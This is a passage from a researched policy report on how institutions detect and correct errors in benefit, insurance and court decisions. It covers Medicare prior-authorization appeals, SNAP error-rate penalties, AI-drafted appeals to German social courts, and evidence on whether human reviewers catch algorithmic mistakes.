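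### Congress and the future of WISeR

In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have sent the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the programme took effect. The health department had called the notice only guidance, but GAO disagreed because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect which claims Medicare paid. GAO did not decide whether the software or its reviewers made good decisions.

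Opponents in Congress have tried several times to stop the programme. A House committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on it, but Congress left the ban out of the spending law it passed the following February (KFF, *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*). The committee approved another ban in June 2026, but that bill stalled. In July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines to reject a Democratic attempt to end the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

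In early December 2026, WISeR is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11. Hanson writes that opponents could use the next spending bill to halt WISeR, and that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said it may instead add more companies, regions and services.

### The errors that cost states money

American food assistance shows what happens when an institution pays for some of its mistakes and not for others. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while states decide who gets them and how much. Every year reviewers check a sample of the households that receive SNAP and calculate each state's *payment error rate*, which is the sum of its overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. In fiscal year 2024,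 the national rate was 10.93 percent, made up of 9.26 percent in overpayments and 1.67 percent in underpayments.

This rate leaves out wrongful refusals because it is based on a sample of families who received benefits. Reviewers check refusals and terminations separately, and their findings count towards a different measure, the *case and procedural error rate*. That measure also includes faulty notices, so it doesn't show how many refusals were wrongful. Congress used to pay bonuses to states that did well on it, but abolished them in 2018.

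Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more must begin paying part of the cost of benefits in the 2028 fiscal year, although some with the highest rates get up to two more years. The state's share is 5 percent for an error rate from 6 to just under 8 percent, 10 percent for a rate from 8 to just under 10, and 15 percent for a rate of 10 or more. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits would owe $300 million a year at an error rate of 10.5 percent and nothing at 5.9 percent.

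States have responded to milder penalties before. The national rate fell from 8.91 percent in 2000 to 3.20 percent in 2013, a period when states faced fines for high rates and could earn bonuses for low ones. Some of that improvement was probably real, but some states, like the Board of Veterans' Appeals with its 94 percent accuracy, had made their figures look better without correcting their decisions. Federal inspectors reported in 2015 that states had been hiding errors from the reviewers, and the Department of Agriculture published no national rate for that year or the next because it didn't trust the data. Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle allegations that they had manipulated their figures. The next national rate, for 2017, was 6.30 percent.

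AI could help states correct errors in benefits. It could compare pay records with what a household reported and catch an overpayment or underpayment before the state issues the benefit, and assistants like those that Code for America and Anthropic are piloting could help caseworkers apply complicated rules. A state under pressure might also use a model to find households whose benefits are likely to be wrong, such as those with irregular pay, and demand more documents from them. Some would fail to produce the documents in time and lose benefits for which they qualified. All of these uses would lower the payment error rate, but only the pay checks and the caseworker assistants would reduce the burden of error on applicants.

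So a state can have excellent tools for finding mistakes and use them only on those that cost it money. An audit of SNAP refusals would use much the same software as an audit of payments, but a governor who has to come up with $300 million has little reason to fund an audit of refusals.

### A grading algorithm that lasted four days

Institutions can fix a fault quickly when it hurts them. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. When results came out on August 13, it had lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades, which universities use to admit students. Students protested in the streets, and on August 17 the government gave every student the higher of the teachers' grade and the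 model's.

The government corrected the system crudely, by withdrawing the model instead of improving it. But it reopened the grading decisions thoroughly, raising grades for students across the country without making each of them appeal. Some students had already lost a university place by then and could not always regain it with their new grades.

Ofqual's model was no easier to change than Robodebt's averaging, but the people it affected got their results on the same morning, knew what grades their teachers had expected, and had parents who could vote. The government could raise the grades at almost no cost to itself because universities had to find the extra places. In Australia, each debtor received a separate demand, often without knowing that the method was at fault, and the government would have to repay the money if it abandoned the method. The maker of the American health-care algorithm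 was closer to Ofqual's position because, once researchers had shown it the fault, it could help them test a new formula without owing anything to the patients the old one had passed over.

An institution that must reopen old cases after repairing a system has a reason not to admit that the system is faulty. Britain's DWP corrected its guidance before it began paying arrears, but it was acting under a Supreme Court judgment. The Australian department had only unpublished tribunal decisions against it, so it could keep using averaging and keep the money it had collected until campaigners and lawyers challenged averaging in open court in 2019.

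## Whether people who are wrongly refused appeal, and what AI help changes

An institution that doesn't look for its own mistakes may still have to correct them when people appeal. Some of the most detailed figures on how often that happens come from Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers. They receive a fixed payment per member, whatever treatment the member gets, so they save money each time they refuse treatment. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, usually the expensive ones, and insurers use both staff and software to review the requests.

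Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

Patients and doctors appealed against 7.5 percent of refusals in 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 they appealed against 1 percent and won 75 percent of the time, according to *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns*, a 2018 report by the US health department's inspector general. The earlier count includes refusals to pay for treatment patients had already received, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. Poor refusal letters may have discouraged some people from appealing. In 2015 CMS cited 45 percent of the contracts it audited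 for letters with incomplete or incorrect information.

In 2026 the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) published two reports on care after a hospital stay, covering 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and doctors appealed 18 percent of refusals for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. Insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals that were appealed, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives much lower overturn rates for other kinds of care, at 36 percent for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. The rehabilitation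 rate ranged from 14 to 86 percent depending on the insurer.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

A patient with clear medical records and a doctor willing to write a letter is more likely to appeal than one whose request plainly broke the rules. We therefore can't conclude from the 2024 figures that insurers get four refusals in five wrong, which would make 3.3 million wrongful refusals in a year.

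Estimating the error rate requires a sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. For the HHS inspector general's 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 percent of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases the insurer had applied a stricter test of its own, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others it had asked for more documents when the patient's records already contained enough.

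An error rate of 13 percent is compatible with an overturn rate of 80 percent. At the 2019 rates, 130 of every 1,000 refusals would be wrongful. Patients and doctors would appeal 75 of the 1,000, and insurers would reverse about 60. Even if all 60 of those refusals were wrongful, 70 of the 130 wrongly refused patients would get no remedy. The real number is probably higher, because insurers also reverse refusals that were correct on the evidence they had at the time, for instance when a doctor sends in a missing record.

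Appeals therefore corrected at most about half of the wrongful refusals in 2019. By 2024, insurers were reversing about 93 of every 1,000 refusals. If 130 of every 1,000 were still wrongful, appeals could have been correcting as many as seven in ten of those. Both estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the error rate may have changed since 2019.

More people could probably win if they appealed. The share of refusals that people appealed grew by half from 2019 to 2024, yet insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals they reconsidered in every one of those years. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional people who appealed later should have lost more often. They seem to have won nearly as often, unless refusals had become easier to overturn.

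Overturn rates also depend on what happens when an insurer stands by its refusal. In Medicare Advantage, the case then goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no such automatic review. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to check their refusals more carefully at the first appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 figures that fit this explanation. The largest insurers reversed 67 percent of the refusals they reconsidered in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federal marketplace. The 67 percent covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it doesn't mean that patients did worse than in 2024.

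Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages. An insurer that received two appeals in a year and granted both could report a rate of 100 percent.

People also quote error rates in court. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) lists a class action against the insurer Humana over nH Predict, an AI model that Humana allegedly used to cut short older patients' rehabilitation. Critics allege that the model has a 90 percent error rate. Nobody can know whether that is true unless someone has sampled the decisions that patients didn't appeal.

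### Appeals against officials

Appeals against officials' decisions often succeed too. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the British law reform charity JUSTICE describes benefit decisions at the Department for Work and Pensions as "frequently being overturned on appeal" and says it could find no process for learning why. At the time, humans were involved in these decisions. Friskney and colleagues found that most unsuccessful disability claimants in Britain never reach a formal appeal, so the British overturn rate also comes from a minority who persist.

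German claimants appear to do far worse. German social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and public health insurance. In the state of Hesse, judges ruled on 22 percent of the claims that ended in 2025, according to the higher social court's report *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026). Claimants won outright in 10 percent of those rulings and partly in another 6 percent.

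But these figures leave out claimants who got what they wanted before a ruling. In the state of Saxony, officials conceded 1,403 claims in 2025 and settled another 576, while claimants withdrew 5,643, according to Medienservice Sachsen. An American insurer's overturn rate includes denials it reverses after an appeal, whereas a German court's success rate excludes cases in which the benefit office gives way before the judge rules.

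Appeals in traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, are hard to compare with those in Medicare Advantage because the two programmes review different services. KFF reports that in 2022 patients and doctors appealed against 6.4 percent of refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 percent of those appeals, a much lower success rate than in Medicare Advantage. But appeal rates within traditional Medicare varied widely by service. People appealed against 19.6 percent of refusals for ambulance transport but only 1.5 percent of refusals for certain medical equipment.

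The 2026 nursing-facility report comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half the requests and refused 14 percent of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. But HHS OIG compared companies, and its figures don't separate automated reviews from human ones.

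No published study appears to compare real appeals against automated decisions with real appeals against officials' decisions in similar cases. The best substitute is an experiment by the research organisation RAND, *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). It asked 5,000 Americans to read two invented cases, one about a job application and one about unemployment benefit, and randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. In the unemployment case, 70 percent of those who read about an algorithm thought the process unfair, compared with 42 percent of those who read about an official. People were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against an algorithm's decision than a person's.

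This is evidence against the fear that people will accept a wrong decision because a computer made it. But the researchers told everyone who or what had decided, while many people accused by Michigan's MiDAS system never learned that software was involved. Ticking a box about legal action is also much easier than finding a lawyer within thirty days. In the survey that Lyons and colleagues cite, 245 social-media users chose not to appeal when a platform removed their content. Some said they didn't know how, and others expected no reply.

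### Who appeals

Researchers know little about who appeals or why. CMS has collected data on Medicare Advantage appeals only as totals for each insurance contract, so researchers can't tell from its figures whether poorer, sicker or less educated patients appeal less often. The Scottish Commission on Social Security reports that there is no current research on why people appeal against decisions on Adult Disability Payment, a disability benefit.

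Some groups are probably much less likely to appeal than others. Claimants who want help with a form but can't get it already do worse, and they will probably struggle to find help with an appeal too. Illness can also make appeals harder. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. If these residents are also less able to appeal, their wrongful refusals will be underrepresented in the overturn rate.

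A patient's doctor or hospital can make up for some of this by appealing on the patient's behalf, and providers often lose income if an insurer refuses to pay. At Kaiser, patients and doctors appealed against 1.6 percent of refusals in 2024, compared with 19.9 percent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have less reason to challenge the insurer. A benefit claimant such as the roofer has no hospital with money at stake, which is one reason insurance figures may not apply to benefit offices.

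### AI help and the rise in claims

Chatbots can now write a formal appeal at almost no cost. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan looked for signs that this was increasing demand for government services. They examined 2,288 potentially affected services across 12 countries and found 84 potential cases in 11 of those countries. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Justice and legal services accounted for 19 cases and benefits for 9.

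They don't claim that AI caused the surges. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared, and officials can mistake one cause for another. But the search probably missed many cases, because officials notice a long, legalistic letter more easily than a short online form that a chatbot filled in.

Some German social courts largely attributed a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Increases were smaller in other German courts. New cases rose by almost 20 percent in Hesse and by 15.6 percent in Berlin, where Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026) reports the highest number in six years. In North Rhine-Westphalia they rose by 9.3 percent to 66,308, still far below the 89,384 of 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The rise followed a long decline. VdK (2026), a German association that campaigns on social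 benefits, calculates that social courts received 182,099 fewer new cases in 2024 than in 2010, and partly blames court procedures that had reduced people's trust.

New cases in Hesse kept rising and were 46 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Wilhelm Wolf, the president of the state's higher social court, attributes the number of cases mainly to a weak economy and the rising cost of living. He describes AI as an added strain because people who use it to write their own claims submit much longer documents that often miss the point of their complaint. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), however, the social court's president writes that much of the sudden rise in urgent applications seems to be due to AI.

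American insurance data show no comparable surge so far. People appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024, even as chatbots became widely available. The new figures for 2025 can't show whether that changed, because insurers don't have to report how many appeals they received.

AI also helps mostly with writing. In 87 percent of the 84 cases, a language model produced text, and people generally handled the rest of the process themselves. This makes it easier to contest a decision for someone who already suspects a mistake. It would have done little for Ms U, who went five years without knowing that DWP owed her money. An agent that checked people's entitlements and alerted them could help with that, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of such advanced use, and the most capable agents cost money.

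### Whether AI-written appeals succeed

There is no good evidence yet on whether AI help makes claims more likely to succeed. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan write that German claimants now challenge refusals more often, especially when a lot of money is involved, but that there is no evidence that their chance of success has increased. In Saxony, the success rate in claims decided by judges fell from 23.35 percent in 2024 to 21.22 percent in 2025. It is too early to attribute this fall to AI. An ordinary claim in Hesse takes nearly 21 months on average, and if Saxony's courts are similarly slow, most of the 2025 rulings concerned claims filed before the surge in challenges.

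Urgent applications should give an earlier answer, because Hesse's courts deal with them in about five weeks. In 2025 judges there ruled fully or partly for the applicant in 16 percent of the urgent cases they decided, the same share as for ordinary claims. But the court doesn't publish separate results for applications that people wrote with AI.

Studies of AI-written insurance letters have mostly assessed the letters themselves. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 medical scenarios. The models scored above 97 percent on average against criteria that doctors had checked, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. The models did badly on administrative details that insurers require, and the study didn't test whether insurers approved more treatment as a result. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes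 that many companies already use AI to draft appeal letters, with varied financial success, and that some reviewers barely consider the letters, in which case better writing won't help much.

An AI-written appeal can also hurt the person who files it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes how Americans without lawyers submit legal citations that a chatbot made up. They are the people AI could help most, but they usually have no access to the commercial databases that lawyers use to check cases. Courts have responded with increasingly severe penalties, so someone who was wrongly refused could also lose money over the appeal.

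A falling success rate wouldn't prove that AI help was useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 75 people appealed and 60 won. If AI help doubled the number of appeals to 150 and the success rate fell from 80 to 60 percent, 90 people would win instead of 60. Wrongly refused people would be better off as a group, but the number of unsuccessful appeals, which the institution considers a waste of time, would rise from 15 to 60.

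### Who pays for cheaper appeals

Easier appeals could move part of the burden of error back to institutions. If nine in ten people who are wrongly refused a benefit give up, the institution saves money, whether or not it means to. If most of them appeal, it has to pay the benefit anyway and pay for the appeal too, so it has more reason to get the first decision right. It may also notice its mistakes sooner.

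However, the institution can also reduce appeals by making them harder. The more attractive option depends partly on who appeals. In the Medicare Advantage example, an insurer that stopped making wrongful refusals could avoid up to 60 of its 75 appeals. A German benefit office would avoid a much smaller share by doing the same if most of the people who take it to court have weak cases. A fee would discourage both those who deserve to win and those who don't, without the office having to change its decisions.

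Some governments have already introduced barriers or considered them. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Japanese authorities blocked certain internet addresses from making submissions to a public consultation. The Netherlands stopped firms from collecting fees on some types of request after a surge in objections to property valuations. Wolf wants Hesse to provide enough staff, make more use of AI in the courts, and reconsider letting people bring benefit cases free of charge.

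A court fee would most deter people with small claims. Suppose a German jobcentre wrongly withholds €200 from a woman who thinks she has a one-in-four chance of winning. The court charges €100 and refunds it if she wins. Her expected gain is €50 and her expected loss is €75, so she drops the claim, even though she is right. At the same odds, a €2,000 claim would be worth the fee. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers especially deter people who are poor or less comfortable with digital services.

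Barriers aren't yet the usual response, though. Governments added them in 14 of the 84 cases, introduced AI tools to handle the extra work in 21, and made small changes to the service in 13. In many places the law forbids fees for welfare applications, although it may still allow them for court cases. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan expect barriers to become more tempting during a sudden surge, because an agency can often impose a fee or limit quickly but may need years to redesign a service.

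If an institution adds neither barriers nor capacity, everyone waits longer. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), an association of German judges, points out that courts must examine AI-generated arguments as carefully as any others. Some AI-generated submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A claimant who wrote two pages by hand may wait behind someone who sent thousands, and go without the benefit in the meantime. Waits haven't grown everywhere. Duisburg's court reduced the average length of a case from 14.8 to 13.65 months in 2025 despite the extra applications, while in Hesse the average for ordinary claims rose from 20 to 20.7 months.

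The judges' association proposes an assisted online service for filing urgent and ordinary cases in the social courts. Such a service could prompt a claimant to state which decision she disputes, what the office got wrong and which document shows it. A judge would then have less to read, and people who don't use chatbots would also get help.

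## Whether a human decision is owed, and whether human review catches errors

A claimant who takes a wrongful refusal to court eventually gets a human judge, whether an official or software made the first decision. Some scholars think certain decisions need human judgment from the start, so an agency can't justify automating them just by showing that software would make fewer mistakes. Governments often compromise by having software prepare or propose a decision and an employee approve it. This protects people from the software's errors only if the employee notices them.

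### The grounds for a human decision

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) starts from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases by design. If 95 of the last 100 roofers with a similar file could do desk work, their results count against the next roofer, even though none of them had his injury.

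Officials generalise too, and one who has just refused forty back-injury claims may skim the next. But she can revise her first impression when a claimant explains why his case is different, while a formula can use only the facts its designers included. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. That objection is weaker against an AI agent, which can read a surgeon's letter. But they also think that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready for and may never be.

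Software might satisfy a more modest version of the idea. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule by how far it accounts for the individual, how uncertain its results are and how much harm it could do. An agency might then rely on a weak pattern to decide who gets a reminder letter, but not to stop a disability pension.

People may also want someone who can answer for the result. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, cites the Australian scholar Will Bateman on laws that require an agency to give reasons. Bateman argues that the reasons must come from the person who used the power, rather than from a lawyer or press officer afterwards. If nobody used the power, it isn't clear whose reasons would count.

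Discretion also allows mercy. Michigan staff were reluctant to find fraud, and no programmer would have written that reluctance into MiDAS. But discretion also lets one judge jail a defendant whom another would have released, so anyone who defends it for its mercy has to accept some arbitrary harshness too.

Australian law treats a human mental process as a necessary part of a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, with one lump sum. He paid it, but the tax office later said it had never decided to waive the remaining interest. Two of the three judges agreed, because no one had gone through the mental process of deciding. The third judge, Kerr, dissented and observed that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming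 unexceptional".

Huggins sees a gap here between the law and the way agencies now work. The case also suggests that requiring a human decision may not always protect people, since the requirement let the tax office disown a letter its own computer had produced.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision because he finds that none of four possible grounds supports it. The grounds are accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the worry that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the person, and harm to others. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

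The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents Huq's argument that machine decisions have room to improve and that a right to a human decision could get in the way. Huq sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to remedy. He concedes that algorithms may perform worse than people at some decisions.

Calibration, the test that New York's new release tool passed, only compares scores with results across many decisions. If 60 percent of applicants qualified, a tool that gave everyone a 60 percent chance of qualifying would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who qualified. So a right to calibration must also require some accuracy. Even then it wouldn't help the roofer, because a system can be accurate and well calibrated over a year's claims and still misread his September letter.

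Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* defends the same right but warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. Its example is wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. Suppose 100 students appeal, and 20 of them have grades that are too low. If reviewers raise 15 of those 20 grades but also 25 of the 80 correct ones, the number of wrong grades rises from 20 to 30. The essay therefore favours reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

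That is a good reason to check how well appeals work, but a weak reason to do without them. The 15 students whose grades were too low still had a right to correct grades, and the school could address the other 25 cases by training its reviewers.

Huq's proposal works best where a decision has a right answer that an agency can check later, such as whether someone earned less than the limit. If the decision depends on whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, the only record to check against may be officials' past decisions. A tool that matched those decisions perfectly would repeat the officials' bad habits too. Binns's argument is strongest for questions like this.

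### What oversight policies assume

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require.

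People who review an algorithm's advice sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, often more readily when the defendant is Black. Green reports one partial exception, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

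The usual ways of improving human review have also had disappointing results. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green thinks part of the problem is the task itself, because agencies usually justify adopting an algorithm by saying it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

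He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a court has no reason to buy a score that never changes a sentence.

More recent research suggests that people can err by ignoring an algorithm's advice as well as by deferring to it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on judges and algorithms, describes one laboratory experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people given advice were more accurate than those without it, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. Some real judges do beat the algorithm. Giving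 a model information that the algorithm lacked improved its predictions of those judges' decisions, which suggests that the judges were using that information. The same information made predictions of the less successful judges' decisions worse.

### Doctors checking language models

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. They got 70.8 percent right alone and 82.6 percent with help, a gain of about 87 correct answers. Anyone who wanted to ban such help would have to explain why patients should go without that gain.

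In the same experiment, physicians were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one of its cited sources supported it. When the model was right and they had been wrong, they switched to its answer 77 percent of the time with a source they thought supported it and 34 percent without one. But when the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer only 35 percent of the time with such a source, compared with 92 percent without one.

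A benefit office could easily run into this problem. An AI agent that refused the roofer would probably cite the March letter, in which a doctor wrote that the roofer could do desk work. A reviewer who looked up the citation would find it accurate and might stop there. To catch the mistake, she would have to look for a document that the agent hadn't cited.

Adding a person doesn't always improve on the model, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials. In one, doctors who could use GPT-4 showed no statistically significant advantage in diagnosis over doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored well. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination didn't clearly beat AI alone. In another experiment, clinicians' diagnoses got worse when researchers deliberately gave them biased recommendations, and visual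 explanations of the advice didn't prevent this.

Reviewers can do better when they edit a draft about events they know. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-written drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatments. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details.

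Human reviewers don't catch every error. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries of hospital stays drafted by a model with ones drafted by physicians, after residents had edited both. Senior doctors rated the two kinds equal in overall quality and the model's as more complete. They also found slightly more invented content in the model's summaries, by about one point on a ten-point scale, though most of it was minor.

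A caseworker usually knows less about a claimant than a doctor knows about a patient she has just treated. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food assistance, mentions one randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. That finding leaves open how often the caseworkers noticed a wrong answer.

### Automation in veterans' claims

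The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) relies on human review on a huge scale. In an investigation for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, VA employees said that an automated tool meant to speed up reviews makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials (Hogan, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, November 2026).

One of the VA's main tools, Automated Decision Support, speeds up gathering and interpreting evidence but doesn't decide the veteran's disability rating. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at the VA, told The War Horse that this work used to take about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending. The VA also uses software to search files, and AI to fill in memos about exposure to toxic substances, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*.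 The department responds to critics that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as its acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, told a House subcommittee, according to FedScoop.

The VA's own figures show the share of claims free of error rising from about 79 percent when the backlog peaked in 2024 to about 83 percent, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026). If both figures are right, the VA would have to decide about 24 percent more claims than it did then for the number with errors to rise. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) gives the VA's accuracy as 94 percent when it counts each medical issue separately and 83.31 percent when it counts whole claims. The two rates are compatible, since a claim with three issues, each decided with 94 percent accuracy, has about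 an 83 percent chance of being entirely right.

But the VA's measure may miss errors. VA staff use a limited checklist, while auditors from the department's inspector general look for any departure from law or policy. One of the inspector general's directors told NOTUS that the auditors find a higher error rate, and that the department's focus on production comes "at the expense of quality".

Even a proven rise in errors wouldn't show that automation caused it, because so much else changed. The VA lost 2,400 claims processors under the Trump administration, brought back mandatory overtime and made its production targets harder to meet. The backlog fell from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to around 70,000. The share of claims denied rose from 35 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Pending requests to review a decision have doubled since Trump took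 office, but they would probably have risen anyway as the VA issued more decisions and more denials. Errors also predate the current tools. According to The War Horse, accuracy has been below the department's target for more than a decade.

Audits by the inspector general (VA OIG) give better evidence about particular tools. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that automated summaries of veterans' files left out relevant evidence. The employees who decided the claims were still responsible for checking everything. MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, from an association of military officers, reports that 27 percent of the high blood pressure claims had errors, so human review had let many mistakes through. The lead auditor called the faults largely technical and fixable, as supporters of automation would expect. But he also recommended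 that the VA study whether the system was faster and better than the traditional process, which suggests that the VA did not yet know in 2023.

The VA now decides some claims by survivors of veterans without human involvement. Orifici's assurance doesn't contradict this, because he was talking about disability claims. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found at least 8,000 decisions or letters that left out findings in the survivor's favour and had other defects, such as incomplete summaries of evidence. At least 2 percent of decisions contained legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The department also checked automated claims less rigorously than manual ones. VA OIG warned that the errors would recur until somebody corrected the rules, because the system applies the same rules every time. The VA's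 quality staff accepted the auditors' error findings, but the department objected to any suggestion that automated and manual claims need identical checklists.

People can also approve other people's work without reading it. In 2024 the VA's inspector general received a complaint that a senior employee in Philadelphia was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day. Even at 200 a day, the employee would have had less than two and a half minutes for each. *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) confirmed that thousands of the approvals were inaccurate. An agency that gives a reviewer that little time can expect the same result whether software or a colleague prepared the decision.

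### An aged-care tool that assessors can't overrule

Some agencies have removed the reviewer's power to overrule the software. In Australia, a trained employee assesses older people who want government-funded care at home. She visits or calls them and records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which scores the answers and puts each person into one of eight funding classes. Liao, in Aged Care Guide, writes that the assessor can't change the class even if it is wrong in her clinical judgment. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* adds that a few exceptions apply in circumstances set in advance.

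HelloCare (2025) found that official guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, however, officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove that power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guidance. The ban on adjusting results took effect on 1 November 2025.

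There is a reasonable case for such a ban. The department wants consistent results across the country, and much of Green's evidence suggests that overrides often make decisions worse. The department also says the tool follows published rules and isn't artificial intelligence. But if an assessor can't correct a wrong result, someone else must be able to. The department hasn't released the technical specifications that outsiders have asked for, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints. The government later offered a way to escalate disputed cases, which HelloCare (2026) dismissed as "a modest administrative fix".

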